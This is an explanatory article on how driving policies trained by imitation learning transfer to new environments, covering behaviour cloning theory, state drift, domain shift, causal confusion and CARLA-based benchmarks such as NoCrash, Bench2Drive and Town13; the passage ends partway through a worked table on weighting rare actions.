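# How driving policies learned from limited demonstrations transfer to new environments, and how the transfer is measured

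## Learning to drive from demonstrations, and what a new environment changes

A driving policy is a function that turns what a vehicle observes into a driving decision. The observations may come from cameras, a laser rangefinder, a speedometer or a map. The decision may be a steering angle and a pedal position, or a planned path for the next few seconds. In most current systems the function is a neural network. One common way to train it is imitation learning, in which engineers record an expert driver, usually a human, together with the vehicle's sensor data, and then adjust the network until its outputs resemble what the expert did. Each such recording is called a demonstration.

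A company may have thousands of hours of demonstrated driving from one city and none from another. The places and conditions that supplied the training data form the source domain, and those where engineers test or use the policy form the target domain. Policies trained by imitation often drive worse in a target domain that their demonstrations did not cover. Researchers have spent years studying how much worse they drive, why, and how to measure the difference reliably.

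Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, described ALVINN, a small network that steered a modified Chevy van using a video camera and a laser rangefinder. ALVINN could learn in under five minutes from a human driver's responses to the road. The training target for each camera image was the direction the person was steering at that moment. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, trace a line from ALVINN to current models that combine images, language and driving actions, and they still list imitation among the main training methods. They also list its weaknesses: good demonstrations are expensive to collect, rare dangerous events hardly appear in them, and a trained policy encounters situations that no demonstration contains.

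### Behaviour cloning and its loss

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define a demonstration as a sequence of pairs, each joining a state (the situation at one moment) to the action taken in it. A real car has only its sensor readings to go on, so here o₁ will stand for the first observation, a₁ for the expert's action at that moment, and so on up to the last pair, oₙ and aₙ. Behaviour cloning treats these pairs as an ordinary supervised learning problem, much like labelling photographs: the observation is the input and the expert's action is the correct answer. Training looks for the network weights θ that make this sum small:

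L(θ) = Σᵢ ‖π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Here π_θ is the policy with weights θ, π_θ(oᵢ) is its output for observation i, and the sum runs over all n pairs. If the expert steered 2 degrees left and the network outputs 3 degrees left, that pair adds 1 to the loss. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard loss in this form. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead has the network predict the car's next five positions, covering 2.5 seconds, and penalises their absolute distance from the positions the human driver reached. When the policy chooses from a short list of actions, such as brake, coast or accelerate, the logarithmic loss, −log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ), is common. It grows as the policy assigns a lower probability to the expert's choice.

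Every observation in this sum comes from a drive on which the expert was in control. The sum also counts each pair separately, so the loss does not measure what would have happened one second after a wrong action.

### State drift

When a human drives neatly down the middle of a lane, the recording holds hours of a centred car and almost nothing of a car that has strayed towards the kerb and is coming back. ALVINN had this difficulty, because a person steering correctly never showed it how to recover. If a policy cloned from such a recording steers slightly wrong, the car ends up a little off-centre, the next camera image looks a little unlike the training images, the next output is likely to be a little worse, and the error can grow. This is called state drift, because the policy's own small mistakes carry it out of the situations the expert demonstrated. Much of the literature calls it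 covariate shift, a term that also covers other kinds of mismatch between training and use.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on the danger, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result in the form that people usually cite. Let a drive consist of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a drive. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the expert encounters. Then

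J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The bound contains T² because one mistake can lead to many others. Until its first mistake, the learner has been in the same situations as the expert, so the chance of a first mistake somewhere in the drive is at most Tε. After that, the learner may be in situations the expert never encountered and may get all the remaining decisions wrong, of which there are at most T. Multiplying Tε by T gives T²ε.

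A 60-second drive at 10 decisions a second has T = 600 decisions. Suppose the policy gets one decision in a thousand wrong, so ε = 0.001. If errors did not affect later situations, the expected number of mistakes would be 600 × 0.001 = 0.6. The worst-case bound is 600² × 0.001 = 360, more than half of the decisions. For a 30-second drive, the two figures are 0.3 and 90. Beyond 100 seconds, the bound exceeds the number of decisions, so it gives no useful limit.

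To show that errors can come near a bound this loose, Ross and colleagues use a sequence-prediction example from Matti Kääriäinen. A predictor receives the previous correct item during training but must rely on its own previous guess at test time, so one slip makes every later guess wrong until a second slip cancels it. With the same 600 steps and the same ε, their formula gives about 126 expected mistakes. Drift usually does less harm in driving, since a car slightly off-centre still has a road in front of it, so its effect on realistic roads has to be measured, as in the Shift & Drift benchmark, rather than inferred from a theorem.

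Ross and colleagues also proved that if ε is the error rate on the situations the learner itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε, in which T is not squared. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To keep this error rate low, they proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which starts like behaviour cloning, with a policy trained on the expert's drives. The learner then drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. These new pairs are added to the old ones, a new policy is trained on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats.

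With the earlier numbers and u = 1, the extra cost falls back to about 0.6, plus a constant that does not grow with the length of the drive. With u = 5 it is about 3. The benefit depends on whether the expert can recover within a few steps. If one bad action puts the car in a ditch, u can be as large as the number of steps in the drive, and the guarantee is no better than before.

Labelling the situations a learner gets into is hard for the expert because, as Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, a person must supply quick control commands without feeling their effect on the car. It can also be unsafe, since some of the most useful situations to label are too dangerous for a human driver.

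### What later theory has narrowed

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) considerably weakened the usual reading of the T² result, which for over a decade was that cloning is inherently bad at long tasks and that online methods such as DAgger are the solution. The older analysis takes ε as given and bounds the damage it can do. Foster and colleagues instead study how many demonstrations a learner needs, and they track the probability of whole drives rather than single decisions.

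Cloning with the logarithmic loss produces a policy whose total penalty over a drive exceeds the expert's by an amount that grows only in proportion to the drive's length and shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the learner can choose the expert's own policy, and that the policy uses the same weights throughout the drive. If the total penalty has a fixed ceiling however long the drive lasts, the excess does not depend on length. Querying the expert online provably cannot improve on this in general without further assumptions. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's gap to the expert did not widen as the task got longer.

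The T² bound still holds for a given ε, but there are good reasons to doubt that real driving meets its conditions.

The most obvious reason a network may be unable to reproduce a human driver's decisions is that the human has more information. The driver may hear a siren or catch a pedestrian's eye, and no setting of the weights can make up for information the sensors never recorded. Spencer and colleagues classify problems by whether the policy class contains the expert, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces the expert's decisions. If it does, plain cloning with enough data suffices. If it doesn't, but the demonstrations cover every situation the learner might reach, a simulator combined with those demonstrations can correct the learner's drift. If the demonstrations also miss some of those situations, the learner needs repeated access to the expert.

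Steering is also continuous, and Foster and colleagues' guarantee depends on a way of matching the expert's choices that is better suited to a short list of options than to a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator does exponentially worse in execution than on the expert's data, even though the system itself is stable and damps out small disturbances. One remedy is to have the policy commit to several actions at a time, known as action chunking. Another is to collect expert data that spreads widely enough around the ideal path for plain cloning to work well, an idea similar to the one used to train ALVINN.

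Finally, human drivers make mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model a demonstrator who acts well apart from a fixed share of random errors, and study how a learner can match that demonstrator without the errors. Once the error share exceeds roughly one over the number of decisions (one in 600 for the minute of driving above), the number of demonstrations that cloning needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the learner can ask the same fallible expert what to do in situations the learner itself reaches, the requirement grows only polynomially. The quadratic penalty is a worst case that favourable conditions can remove, but human driving data probably do not fully meet those conditions.

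### Domain shift

A cloned policy can drift even on the streets where its demonstrations were recorded. Domain shift is a separate problem, a difference between the source and target domains that exists regardless of how the policy drives. In a new city, even a policy that copied the expert perfectly would receive images unlike any in the recordings. DAgger does not address domain shift if the learner and the expert drive only in the source domain.

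One kind of domain shift changes which inputs a policy receives but not the correct response to each. The inputs may differ in appearance (weather, building style, the look of road signs), road geometry or traffic density. For example, traffic lights may hang over the middle of the junction in the source city but stand on poles at the kerb in the target city. A red light means stop in both cities, but the policy may fail to find it because it was never trained on images with lights at the kerb.

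How badly a cloned policy can fail in a new environment depends on what the demonstrations leave undetermined. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which the expert's situations in the two environments do not overlap at all and even infinitely many source demonstrations cannot determine the right action in the new one. Many policies will agree perfectly on the recorded data but differ everywhere else, and the cloning loss cannot distinguish between them. In practice, situations in different cities do overlap, and a neural network often responds sensibly to images similar to those it was trained on, but minimizing the loss does not guarantee that it will.

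Goel and colleagues' algorithm keeps a small set of policies that are all consistent with the demonstrations, and runs one of them for as long as the others would take the same action. At the first disagreement, the vehicle gives up control or pulls over. To choose the policies, the algorithm uses recordings of the expert in the target environment that show the situations but not the actions, which for cars could mean ordinary dashcam footage. In their example, a car trained only on dry, sunny roads is sent into a blizzard. The algorithm would make the car safer, but would not enable it to drive through the snow.

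The other kind of domain shift changes the right action for the same input. An empty two-lane road in Britain may look much like one in France, but drivers keep left in Britain and right in France. Local rules and habits also change the right action in smaller ways. Turning right at a red light is generally illegal in Japan, Britain and Singapore and mostly legal in China and the United States, according to *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026). Rules and habits also vary within the United States. Zhu and colleagues note that New York City bans the turn while San Francisco allows it, and that drivers in Pittsburgh commonly let an oncoming car turn left in front of them just as the light goes green.

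Cloning cannot settle such cases by itself. When the training data mixes British and French demonstrations in equal parts, an empty road may offer nothing to identify the country. Half the experts drive 1.5 metres to the left of the centre line and half drive 1.5 metres to the right. If the policy outputs a position x, the average squared loss is ½(x + 1.5)² + ½(x − 1.5)² = x² + 2.25, which is smallest at x = 0, the middle of the road. Absolute distance is no better, because it gives the same loss for every position between the two correct ones. More data of the same sort would only fit the policy more closely to a bad answer. With French data alone the loss could fall to zero, but the car would then drive on the wrong side in Britain.

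Zhu and colleagues call learning from many places without location an ill-posed problem, and they give their policy the region as an extra input. A system could instead work out the region from licence plates, signs and road markings. To test how well current models do this, Ma and colleagues showed nine vision-language models (models that take in images and text together) driving scenes from six countries and asked 5,053 multiple-choice questions, without ever naming the country. They had kept only questions where local rules matter, which they identified by swapping in other countries' rules. For the open-source models, accuracy on the same type of task differed by tens of percentage points between countries. Ma and colleagues attribute most of the errors to missing knowledge of local rules, and a smaller part to misreading the scene. Supplying the relevant rule recovered much of the lost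 accuracy, while supplying a wrong one reduced accuracy much further. Because the models answered questions and did not drive, the results are evidence of what such models know and only indirectly of how they would drive.

The two kinds of domain shift need different remedies. Training on varied source data can prepare a policy for new appearances, because the rule "stop at red" holds everywhere. To learn which side of the road Britain uses, however, the policy needs some information about the target domain, such as a rule, a map or a few local demonstrations. Moving between cities usually involves both kinds of shift, and any resulting errors also add to state drift.

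### Memorisation and causal confusion

A policy can also score well through memorisation, where good performance depends on having met the same places or traffic in training. For example, if a fleet passes one junction two hundred times and always turns left there, a network can fit those recordings by linking the turn to the petrol station on the corner while ignoring the lane markings. If the test drives pass the same petrol station, the policy will score very well, but the score will be almost no help in predicting how it will drive in another town. The usual safeguard is to split the data by location, so that no place appears in both the training and test sets.

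Causal confusion is reliance on a cue that accompanies the right action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, in which the camera view includes a dashboard indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. A cloned policy can achieve a low loss by braking only when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the brake is applied, so this policy would never start braking on its own. If the dashboard were masked out, the same network would have to rely on what is on the road, such as a pedestrian ahead, and would drive better despite having less information.

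Speed and past actions can mislead a policy in the same way as the brake light. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists two well-known forms of this error. In the inertia problem, a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped, because most stopped cars in the recordings are waiting at a light. In the copycat problem, a policy that receives its recent history learns to repeat its last action. De Haan and colleagues cite a related experiment in the video game GTA V, in which two identical networks learned to drive from overhead images, one with the car's past positions and one without. The network with the history predicted held-out expert actions better, but when driving it covered little more than half the distance of the other (144.92 against 268.95) and had about twice the collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

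Researchers disagree about how to explain this problem. De Haan and colleagues treat it as a failure to find the true causes of the expert's actions. They propose finding those causes experimentally, by training a network that can work with any subset of its inputs and then using expert answers or actual driving results to pick the right subset. Spencer and colleagues reply that nothing relevant was hidden from the learner in those experiments, and that cloning would find the right policy given unlimited, sufficiently varied data. They attribute the problem to state drift made worse by feedback, as when a policy brakes by mistake at a yellow light and then keeps braking because it has just braked. Both sides accept that the problem occurs, but the explanation affects the choice of remedy. Transfer adds a further risk, because a cue that happened to accompany the right action throughout the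 source domain may not do so in the target domain.

### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Open-loop evaluation compares the policy's output with the recorded expert's action at each moment, without letting the policy drive. The next observation always comes from the recording, so state drift cannot occur. In closed-loop evaluation the policy drives, in a simulator or on a road, and its actions determine what it observes next. Open-loop tests need only recorded data, so they are cheap and easy to repeat. Closed-loop tests need either a road and a safety driver or a simulator good enough to trust, and simulator users must decide whether the simulated traffic reacts to the car or replays its recorded movements. The two methods can rank the same planners in opposite order, as happened with planners tested on the nuPlan driving dataset, and Xu and colleagues report a general move towards closed-loop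 benchmarks. Closed-loop testing alone does not expose memorisation, because a policy that has memorised a town may drive very well there and show the flaw only when it is tested elsewhere.

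## Trained in one simulated town, tested in another: the NoCrash benchmark

Since 2017, researchers have often used CARLA, a free driving simulator first released with two towns, to test policies in an unfamiliar town. The early scores are outdated because current policies drive far better, but the experiments isolated problems that researchers still face.

### CARLA and its two towns

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) is a driving simulator built on Unreal Engine 4, a video-game engine. Its Town01 has 2.9 km of road and its Town02 has 1.4 km, and the two towns differ in layout, textures and 3D models. Simulated cars keep to their lanes and obey traffic lights, while pedestrians may step into the road anywhere. The simulator tracks the exact position of every object, so it can log each collision and each time a wheel goes onto the sidewalk, which makes closed-loop evaluation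 cheap and safe.

Their protocol became the standard one. Researchers train a policy only in Town01, in four weather conditions, then test it in both towns, in those four conditions and two new ones. A score in Town02 therefore measures zero-shot transfer, which means using a policy in a target domain without training it on data from there. In each of 25 episodes, the car must reach a given destination within the time the best route would take at 10 km/h. In this first version, a crash did not end the episode, and the policies could ignore traffic lights.

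Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a policy to imitate 14 hours of human driving. On the hardest task, driving across town among other cars and pedestrians, the policy completed 83% of episodes in familiar conditions, 82% in new weather and 38% in the new town. They also built a conventional system with separate modules for seeing, planning and steering, whose completion rate fell from 77% in familiar conditions to 24% in the new town. They attributed the larger drop in the new town to the training data, which covered several kinds of weather but only one town.

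The success rates understate the drop in performance from Town01 to Town02, because routes in Town02 were about half as long and a policy could hit several things and still arrive. The cloned policy hit a static object every 5.4 km in Town01 and every 0.4 km in Town02. It strayed into the opposite lane every 33 km in Town01 and every 1.1 km in Town02.

### Adding a turn command

The cloned policy in that experiment received a turn command along with the camera image. An image of a junction doesn't show where the driver is going, so the right action is ambiguous, as it was on the empty road in the mix of British and French demonstrations. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, solved this by having the driver press a button before each junction to record whether they intended to turn left, turn right, go straight on or follow the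 road. The network processes the image with the same layers for all four commands, then uses a separate output branch for each.

The policy learned from only two hours of driving in Town01. To counter state drift, the software gradually pushed the steering off course during about 12 minutes of that driving, and the recording kept the driver's corrections but not the pushes. On routes of at least 1 km, the policy completed 88% of episodes in Town01 and 64% in Town02. Without the navigation command, it completed 20% in Town01.

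A variant trained without data augmentation (random changes to brightness, contrast, blur and so on) completed 80% of episodes in Town01 but none in Town02. Anyone who tested it only in Town01 would have thought it nearly as good as the full version. Leaving out the steering disturbances instead cut success to 56% in Town01 and 22% in Town02.

Codevilla and colleagues also tested the method on a one-fifth-scale truck, trained on two hours of remote-control driving in a residential area. The truck completed a course of 14 intersections without missing a turn and averaged less than one human intervention per run. They then ran it in three places that looked very different, where it followed the lane and obeyed commands, but they reported no scores for those runs.

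### The NoCrash test

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) argued that the original CARLA tasks mostly tested lane keeping and right-angle turns. Their benchmark, NoCrash, kept the two towns and the split of weather conditions but failed an episode at the first collision above a set force. Its three tasks use the same 25 pairs of start and end points in an empty town, in regular traffic, and in dense traffic with many pedestrians. Running a red light does not end an episode, but the researchers counted those violations separately.

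The demonstrations came from an automated expert with access to the simulator's internal data, including the position of every car and pedestrian. It drove at a steady 35 km/h on straight roads, slowed to about 15 km/h for turns and never overtook. The researchers recorded more than 400 hours in Town01, kept 100 after filtering, and trained most policies on 10. Their best policy, CILRS, takes as input one image from a forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a turn command. Its image-processing part had already been trained to classify objects using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

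The table gives the percentage of episodes that CILRS completed, averaged over three runs of the benchmark.

| Traffic | Town01, training weather | Town01, new weather | Town02, training weather | Town02, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 97 | 96 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 83 | 77 | 49 | 56 |
| Dense | 42 | 47 | 23 | 24 |

The older policies did worse. The original turn-command policy scored 13% in regular traffic and 2% in dense traffic when both the town and the weather were new.

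### Heavier traffic, larger losses

Changing only the weather lowered the policy's success rate slightly. Moving to the new town lowered it a lot, and the share lost grew with traffic. In the training weather, CILRS kept 68% of its Town01 success rate in an empty Town02, 59% in regular traffic and 55% in dense traffic. With both town and weather new, the figures are 93%, 67% and 57%. Measured in percentage points, the loss did not grow steadily with traffic (31, 34 and 19 in the training weather), because the policy already failed most Town01 episodes in dense traffic and its success rate had less room to fall.

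The causes of failure changed too. In an empty Town02, the policy mostly hit static objects or ran out of time. In dense traffic, collisions with other vehicles ended 18% of episodes in Town01 and 39% in Town02. So the policy's responses to other cars transferred badly, even though the cars followed the same driving rules in both towns.

Surprisingly, in an empty Town02, CILRS did much better in new weather (90%) than in the weather it had trained on (66%). Codevilla and colleagues note that earlier work had found similar reversals. The weather conditions evidently differ in difficulty, so new weather is not always harder to drive in.

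### More of the same demonstrations

The researchers next trained CILRS on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations, four times each. In most conditions, 10 hours gave the best policy. When both the town and the weather were new, going from 10 hours to 100 reduced the success rate from 91% to 55% in the empty town, from 57% to 43% in regular traffic and from 25% to 13% in dense traffic. In Town02 with familiar weather, the extra data made little difference.

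The same pattern appears in how often the policies ran red lights. In Town01, the policy trained on 10 hours of data ran 47% of the red lights it met, and the policy trained on 100 hours ran 27%. When both the town and the weather were new, the rate was higher with more data, at 78% for the 100-hour policy and 64% for the 10-hour policy. The additional recordings taught the network to stop at Town01's lights but taught it little about traffic lights in general.

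This is less surprising given how little road Town01 has. Even at an average of 15 km/h, 100 hours of driving covers 1,500 km, enough to drive every street in the town about 500 times. Most of the extra 90 hours must have repeated corners and traffic lights already recorded in the first 10. The researchers also saw that the policy reacted better to car models and colours that were common in the data.

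The finding depends partly on pretraining. Without ImageNet pretraining, policies trained on 100 hours of data did best, though still worse than pretrained policies trained on less data. All the data also came from one town and one expert, so the experiment is no evidence against collecting more varied data.

### The inertia problem

Much of the drop in performance with extra data came from cars that stopped and never set off again. In the empty Town02 with new weather, the policy trained on 10 hours of demonstrations ran out of time in 4% of episodes, and the one trained on 100 hours did so in 42%. Codevilla and colleagues counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car had stood still with no throttle for at least the last 8 seconds. The share of these failures rose with more training data.

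The problem comes from the recordings. Suppose the expert waits 20 seconds at a red light and the simulator saves ten frames a second. About 199 of those 200 frames pair zero speed with no throttle, and one pairs zero speed with setting off. A network that ignores the light and stays put whenever its speed is zero gets 99.5% of the frames right. If such a policy stops needlessly while driving, perhaps for an odd shadow, it stays stopped because its speed is zero.

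The policy needs the car's speed to judge its braking, and one image does not reveal it, so the researchers kept speed as an input and trained the network to also estimate it from the image alone. To do so, the network has to pick out things that go with speed, such as free road ahead or the colour of a light. When both the town and the weather were new, this second task raised success from 66% to 90% in the empty town and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

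De Haan and colleagues showed the underlying mechanism, causal confusion, in controlled tasks using a toy car that must climb out of a valley, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. They trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action as an additional input. This input was either an extra number or a small symbol on the game screen. The networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted unseen expert moves better than the other network but scored fewer points.

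The match with the inertia problem is imperfect. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues added the misleading input themselves, in simplified settings. Their method of trying out subsets of the inputs found the useless one within tens of trial runs on the toy car and the hopping robot. On a road, speed is partly misleading and partly essential, so a method that can only keep or discard an input does not fit the problem well.

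Researchers have since found fixes for several specific forms of causal confusion. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, no one has shown that any of these fixes works on another form, and the one general remedy, querying the expert as DAgger does, is resource-intensive.

### Different seeds, different drivers

Training a network involves chance because software uses a number called the seed to randomly set the initial weights and the order of the examples. Codevilla and colleagues trained CILRS twelve times, changing only the seed. They report a variance in success rate of 23% in the empty town, 26% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. Starting from ImageNet weights reduced these figures to 4%, 12% and 38%, a large drop in the empty town but a small one in dense traffic.

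The random seed also changed how the policy failed. Of two policies trained with the same data and settings, one often drove into other vehicles, while the other tended to stop for no good reason until time ran out.

Variation between training runs weakens many comparisons from the period. The margins of error in the main NoCrash results, typically two or three points, don't include it. They come from running the benchmark three times, because that version of CARLA did not behave identically on each run. For the older CARLA tasks, the researchers reported the best of five seeds. A ten-point difference in dense traffic between two policies, each trained once, is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than the other.

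### One town as a test of transfer

Testing in Town02 can reveal that a policy has memorised its surroundings, because none of the town's streets appear in the training data. The policy that fell from 80% to zero shows how misleading a good Town01 score can be. A good Town02 score is harder to interpret, because both towns were made by the same artists in the same engine, with the same 16 vehicle models and the same software controlling the traffic. Moving between them changes the look of the streets and the layout of the roads but, unlike a move from France to Britain, never changes the right action for a given scene. A policy that had learned the habits of CARLA's simulated drivers could do well in both towns and badly anywhere else.

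It is also hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the transfer, because the NoCrash study has no native reference, which is the score of a policy trained on data from the target domain and tested on the same test set. In regular traffic and familiar weather, CILRS scored 83% in Town01 and 49% in Town02. If a policy trained in Town02 had scored 60% there, only 11 points of the 34-point drop would come from the transfer, and the other 23 would come from Town02 being harder. With only one target town, the study also can't show whether the result is typical of new towns.

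### CARLA policies in 2026

CARLA now offers about a dozen towns, though *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that most studies in its field still used only a few, particularly Town01 and Town02. Many imitation-trained policies are now compared on Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one hazardous situation such as a merge or an emergency stop. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. Hitting a pedestrian, for example, halves the factor. The success rate counts only routes the policy finishes without an infraction.

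Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 for UniAD, a widely used camera-based policy, and 84 for the paper's own version of TransFuser++, which combines a camera with a laser scanner. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 95 and a success rate of 87% for TransFuser v6, the successor to TransFuser++. PDM-Lite, a hand-written expert with access to the simulator's internal data, scores 97. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists scores from 65 to 79 for six policies built around language models.

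Better demonstrations explain part of the rise. The expert, PDM-Lite, used to slow down for pedestrians while parked cars still hid them from the learner's camera. When Zimmerlin and colleagues made it wait to brake until the pedestrian was in view, policies that learned from it hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, although the expert itself drove no more safely than before.

Bench2Drive does not test transfer to new places. Its official training set covers 12 towns, according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), and its test routes also cover 12, according to *BLUE* (2026). Zimmerlin et al. and Nguyen et al. state that policies have seen the test towns during training. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) makes the same objection and compares the benchmark to a robotaxi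 service that operates only in a mapped area.

Town13 can serve as an unseen test town. It covers 100 square kilometres and has 20 official test routes, which average 12.4 km and contain about 100 hazardous situations each. The rules forbid training on data from it. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) uses a different split, training in Town05 and Town06 and testing in Town03 and Town04.

The long routes exposed a flaw in the driving score. Let I be the share of its score that a policy keeps, on average, for each kilometre it drives, and let L be the length of the route in kilometres. After a fraction x of the route, the expected score is roughly

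100 · x · I^(xL)

which is highest at x = −1/(L ln I). With L = 10.3 and I = 0.43, Zimmerlin and colleagues' estimates for their own policy, the best place to stop is 11.5% of the way along, after 1.2 km. When they made the policy stop after about 1.5 km, its score on Town13 rose from 1.08 to 3.73. They proposed a normalised score, 100 · x · I, which always rewards driving further.

Nguyen and colleagues used the normalised score and supplied the native reference that NoCrash lacked, a policy trained with data from the test town. On the Town13 routes, TransFuser v6 scored 14.65 with Town13 data in its training and 4.04 without, a loss of more than 70%. The policy trained without Town13 data completed 40% of the route distance, while the one trained with it completed 72%. PDM-Lite scored 58.5.

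The drop from 95 on Bench2Drive to 4 on Town13 is thus mostly due to the longer routes, since even the policy trained in Town13 scored only 15. A policy that handles each hazard cleanly 87% of the time has less than a one-in-a-million chance of handling 100 in a row. On 400 short Town13 routes with one hazard each, Zimmerlin and colleagues' TransFuser++ scored 85 without training there, about the same as on Bench2Drive. The comparison is loose because the routes differ, but it suggests that an unfamiliar CARLA town now lowers scores only a little on short drives but a lot on long ones.

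Policies can also meet unfamiliar hazards, which *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests with 100 pairs of short routes in Town13. The routes in each pair share the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA hazard and the other an altered version, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven learned policies, the altered routes lowered the success rate by an average of 22.8%. PDM-Lite, extended to cover the new hazards, lost under 2%, so the routes are solvable. PlanT 2.0, a learned policy that receives the exact positions of objects instead of camera images, steered around roadworks perfectly, but failed every time once the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign standing in the lane.

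## Learning from only eight demonstration routes

In the NoCrash experiments, policies trained on 100 hours of driving in Town01 often transferred worse than those trained on 10, partly because the cars stopped and never set off again. In *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving*, Antonelo, Couto and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on only about half an hour of driving. An automated expert drove ten set routes in Town01, braking for red lights and setting off again on green, with no other cars or pedestrians. Recording ten times a second gave 21,287 observation-action pairs from about 36 minutes and 8 km of driving. The researchers trained the policy on eight of the routes, then tested it in Town01 and in Town02, where it had never driven.

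With plain behaviour cloning, the policy scored 81 out of 100 in Town01 and 34 in Town02. When the loss was changed to give rare actions more weight, the scores rose to 100 and 98. Town02 was equally unfamiliar to both policies, so the change of town alone can't explain the first policy's drop from 81 to 34.

### A top-down drawing in, a range of actions out

The policy's main input is a bird's-eye-view image, a top-down drawing centred on the car, which CARLA produces from its own map. The policy has no camera. The image has 192 × 192 pixels and six layers. Three layers show the planned route, the drivable road and the lane boundaries, and the other three show the traffic lights as they were 1, 9 and 16 time steps earlier. The policy also receives the car's speed and its own last acceleration and steering commands. One network condenses the image into 256 numbers, another does the same for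 the speed and past commands, and a third turns the two sets into an action.

An action consists of a steering value and an acceleration value, each between −1 and 1. Negative acceleration means braking, so the car can't brake and accelerate at once. For each value, the network outputs a probability distribution over the whole range. Antonelo and colleagues used the Beta distribution because it covers a limited interval, whereas the familiar bell curve would give some probability to turning the wheel further than it goes. The network sets the two shape parameters, α and β, afresh for every observation. With the action a rescaled to x = (a + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1, the density is

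f(x; α, β) = x^(α−1) · (1 − x)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The plain cloning loss is the average negative logarithm of the density that the network gave to the expert's actions:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ [log f(xᵢ; αᵢ, βᵢ) for acceleration + log f(xᵢ; αᵢ, βᵢ) for steering]

If the network outputs α = β = 10 for steering, it predicts with fairly high confidence that the car should go straight. If the expert did go straight, the density there is 3.5 and the steering term adds −1.26 to the sum. If the expert turned the wheel halfway to one side, the density is 0.26 and the term adds 1.33. With α = β = 1, every steering value has the same density, and the term adds 0 in both cases.

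### Making rare actions count

The sum counts every recorded moment equally, and most of those moments show steady driving. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) proves that cloning weights each kind of behaviour by how often it occurs in the data, which biases the policy towards common behaviours. In the Town01 recordings, the most common action was going straight at constant acceleration, and the rarest was accelerating hard and briefly after a light turned green.

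The copycat problem makes that burst even harder to learn, because the policy's inputs include its own last command. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* that a network which repeats the last command makes only one mistake per red light on the recordings.

Antonelo and colleagues' remedy was to estimate how common each action is and to weight it by the inverse. Their tool, a kernel density estimate, places a small bell curve K on every recorded action aⱼ and adds the curves up, so that the total is high where many actions lie close together:

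ĝ(a) = (1/(N·h)) Σⱼ K((a − aⱼ)/h), with K(u) = e^(−u²/2) / √(2π)

The bandwidth h sets the width of each curve. Every training pair gets the weight wᵢ = 1/ĝ(aᵢ), which multiplies both of its terms in the loss.

Suppose a recording has 1,000 moments and we look only at acceleration. Its value is 0.3 in the 800 moments when the car drives steadily, −1 in the 190 when it holds the brake, and 1.0 in the 10 when it sets off. The bandwidth is 0.2, as in *Hierarchical Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Mid-level Input Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Couto and Antonelo, 2023), an earlier study with the same ten routes.

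| Action | Share of moments | Density ĝ | Weight 1/ĝ | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady driving | 80% | 1.60 | 0.63 | 35% |
| Holding the brake | 19% | 0.38 | 2.64 | 35% |
| Setting off | 1% | 0.023 | 42.7 | 30% |

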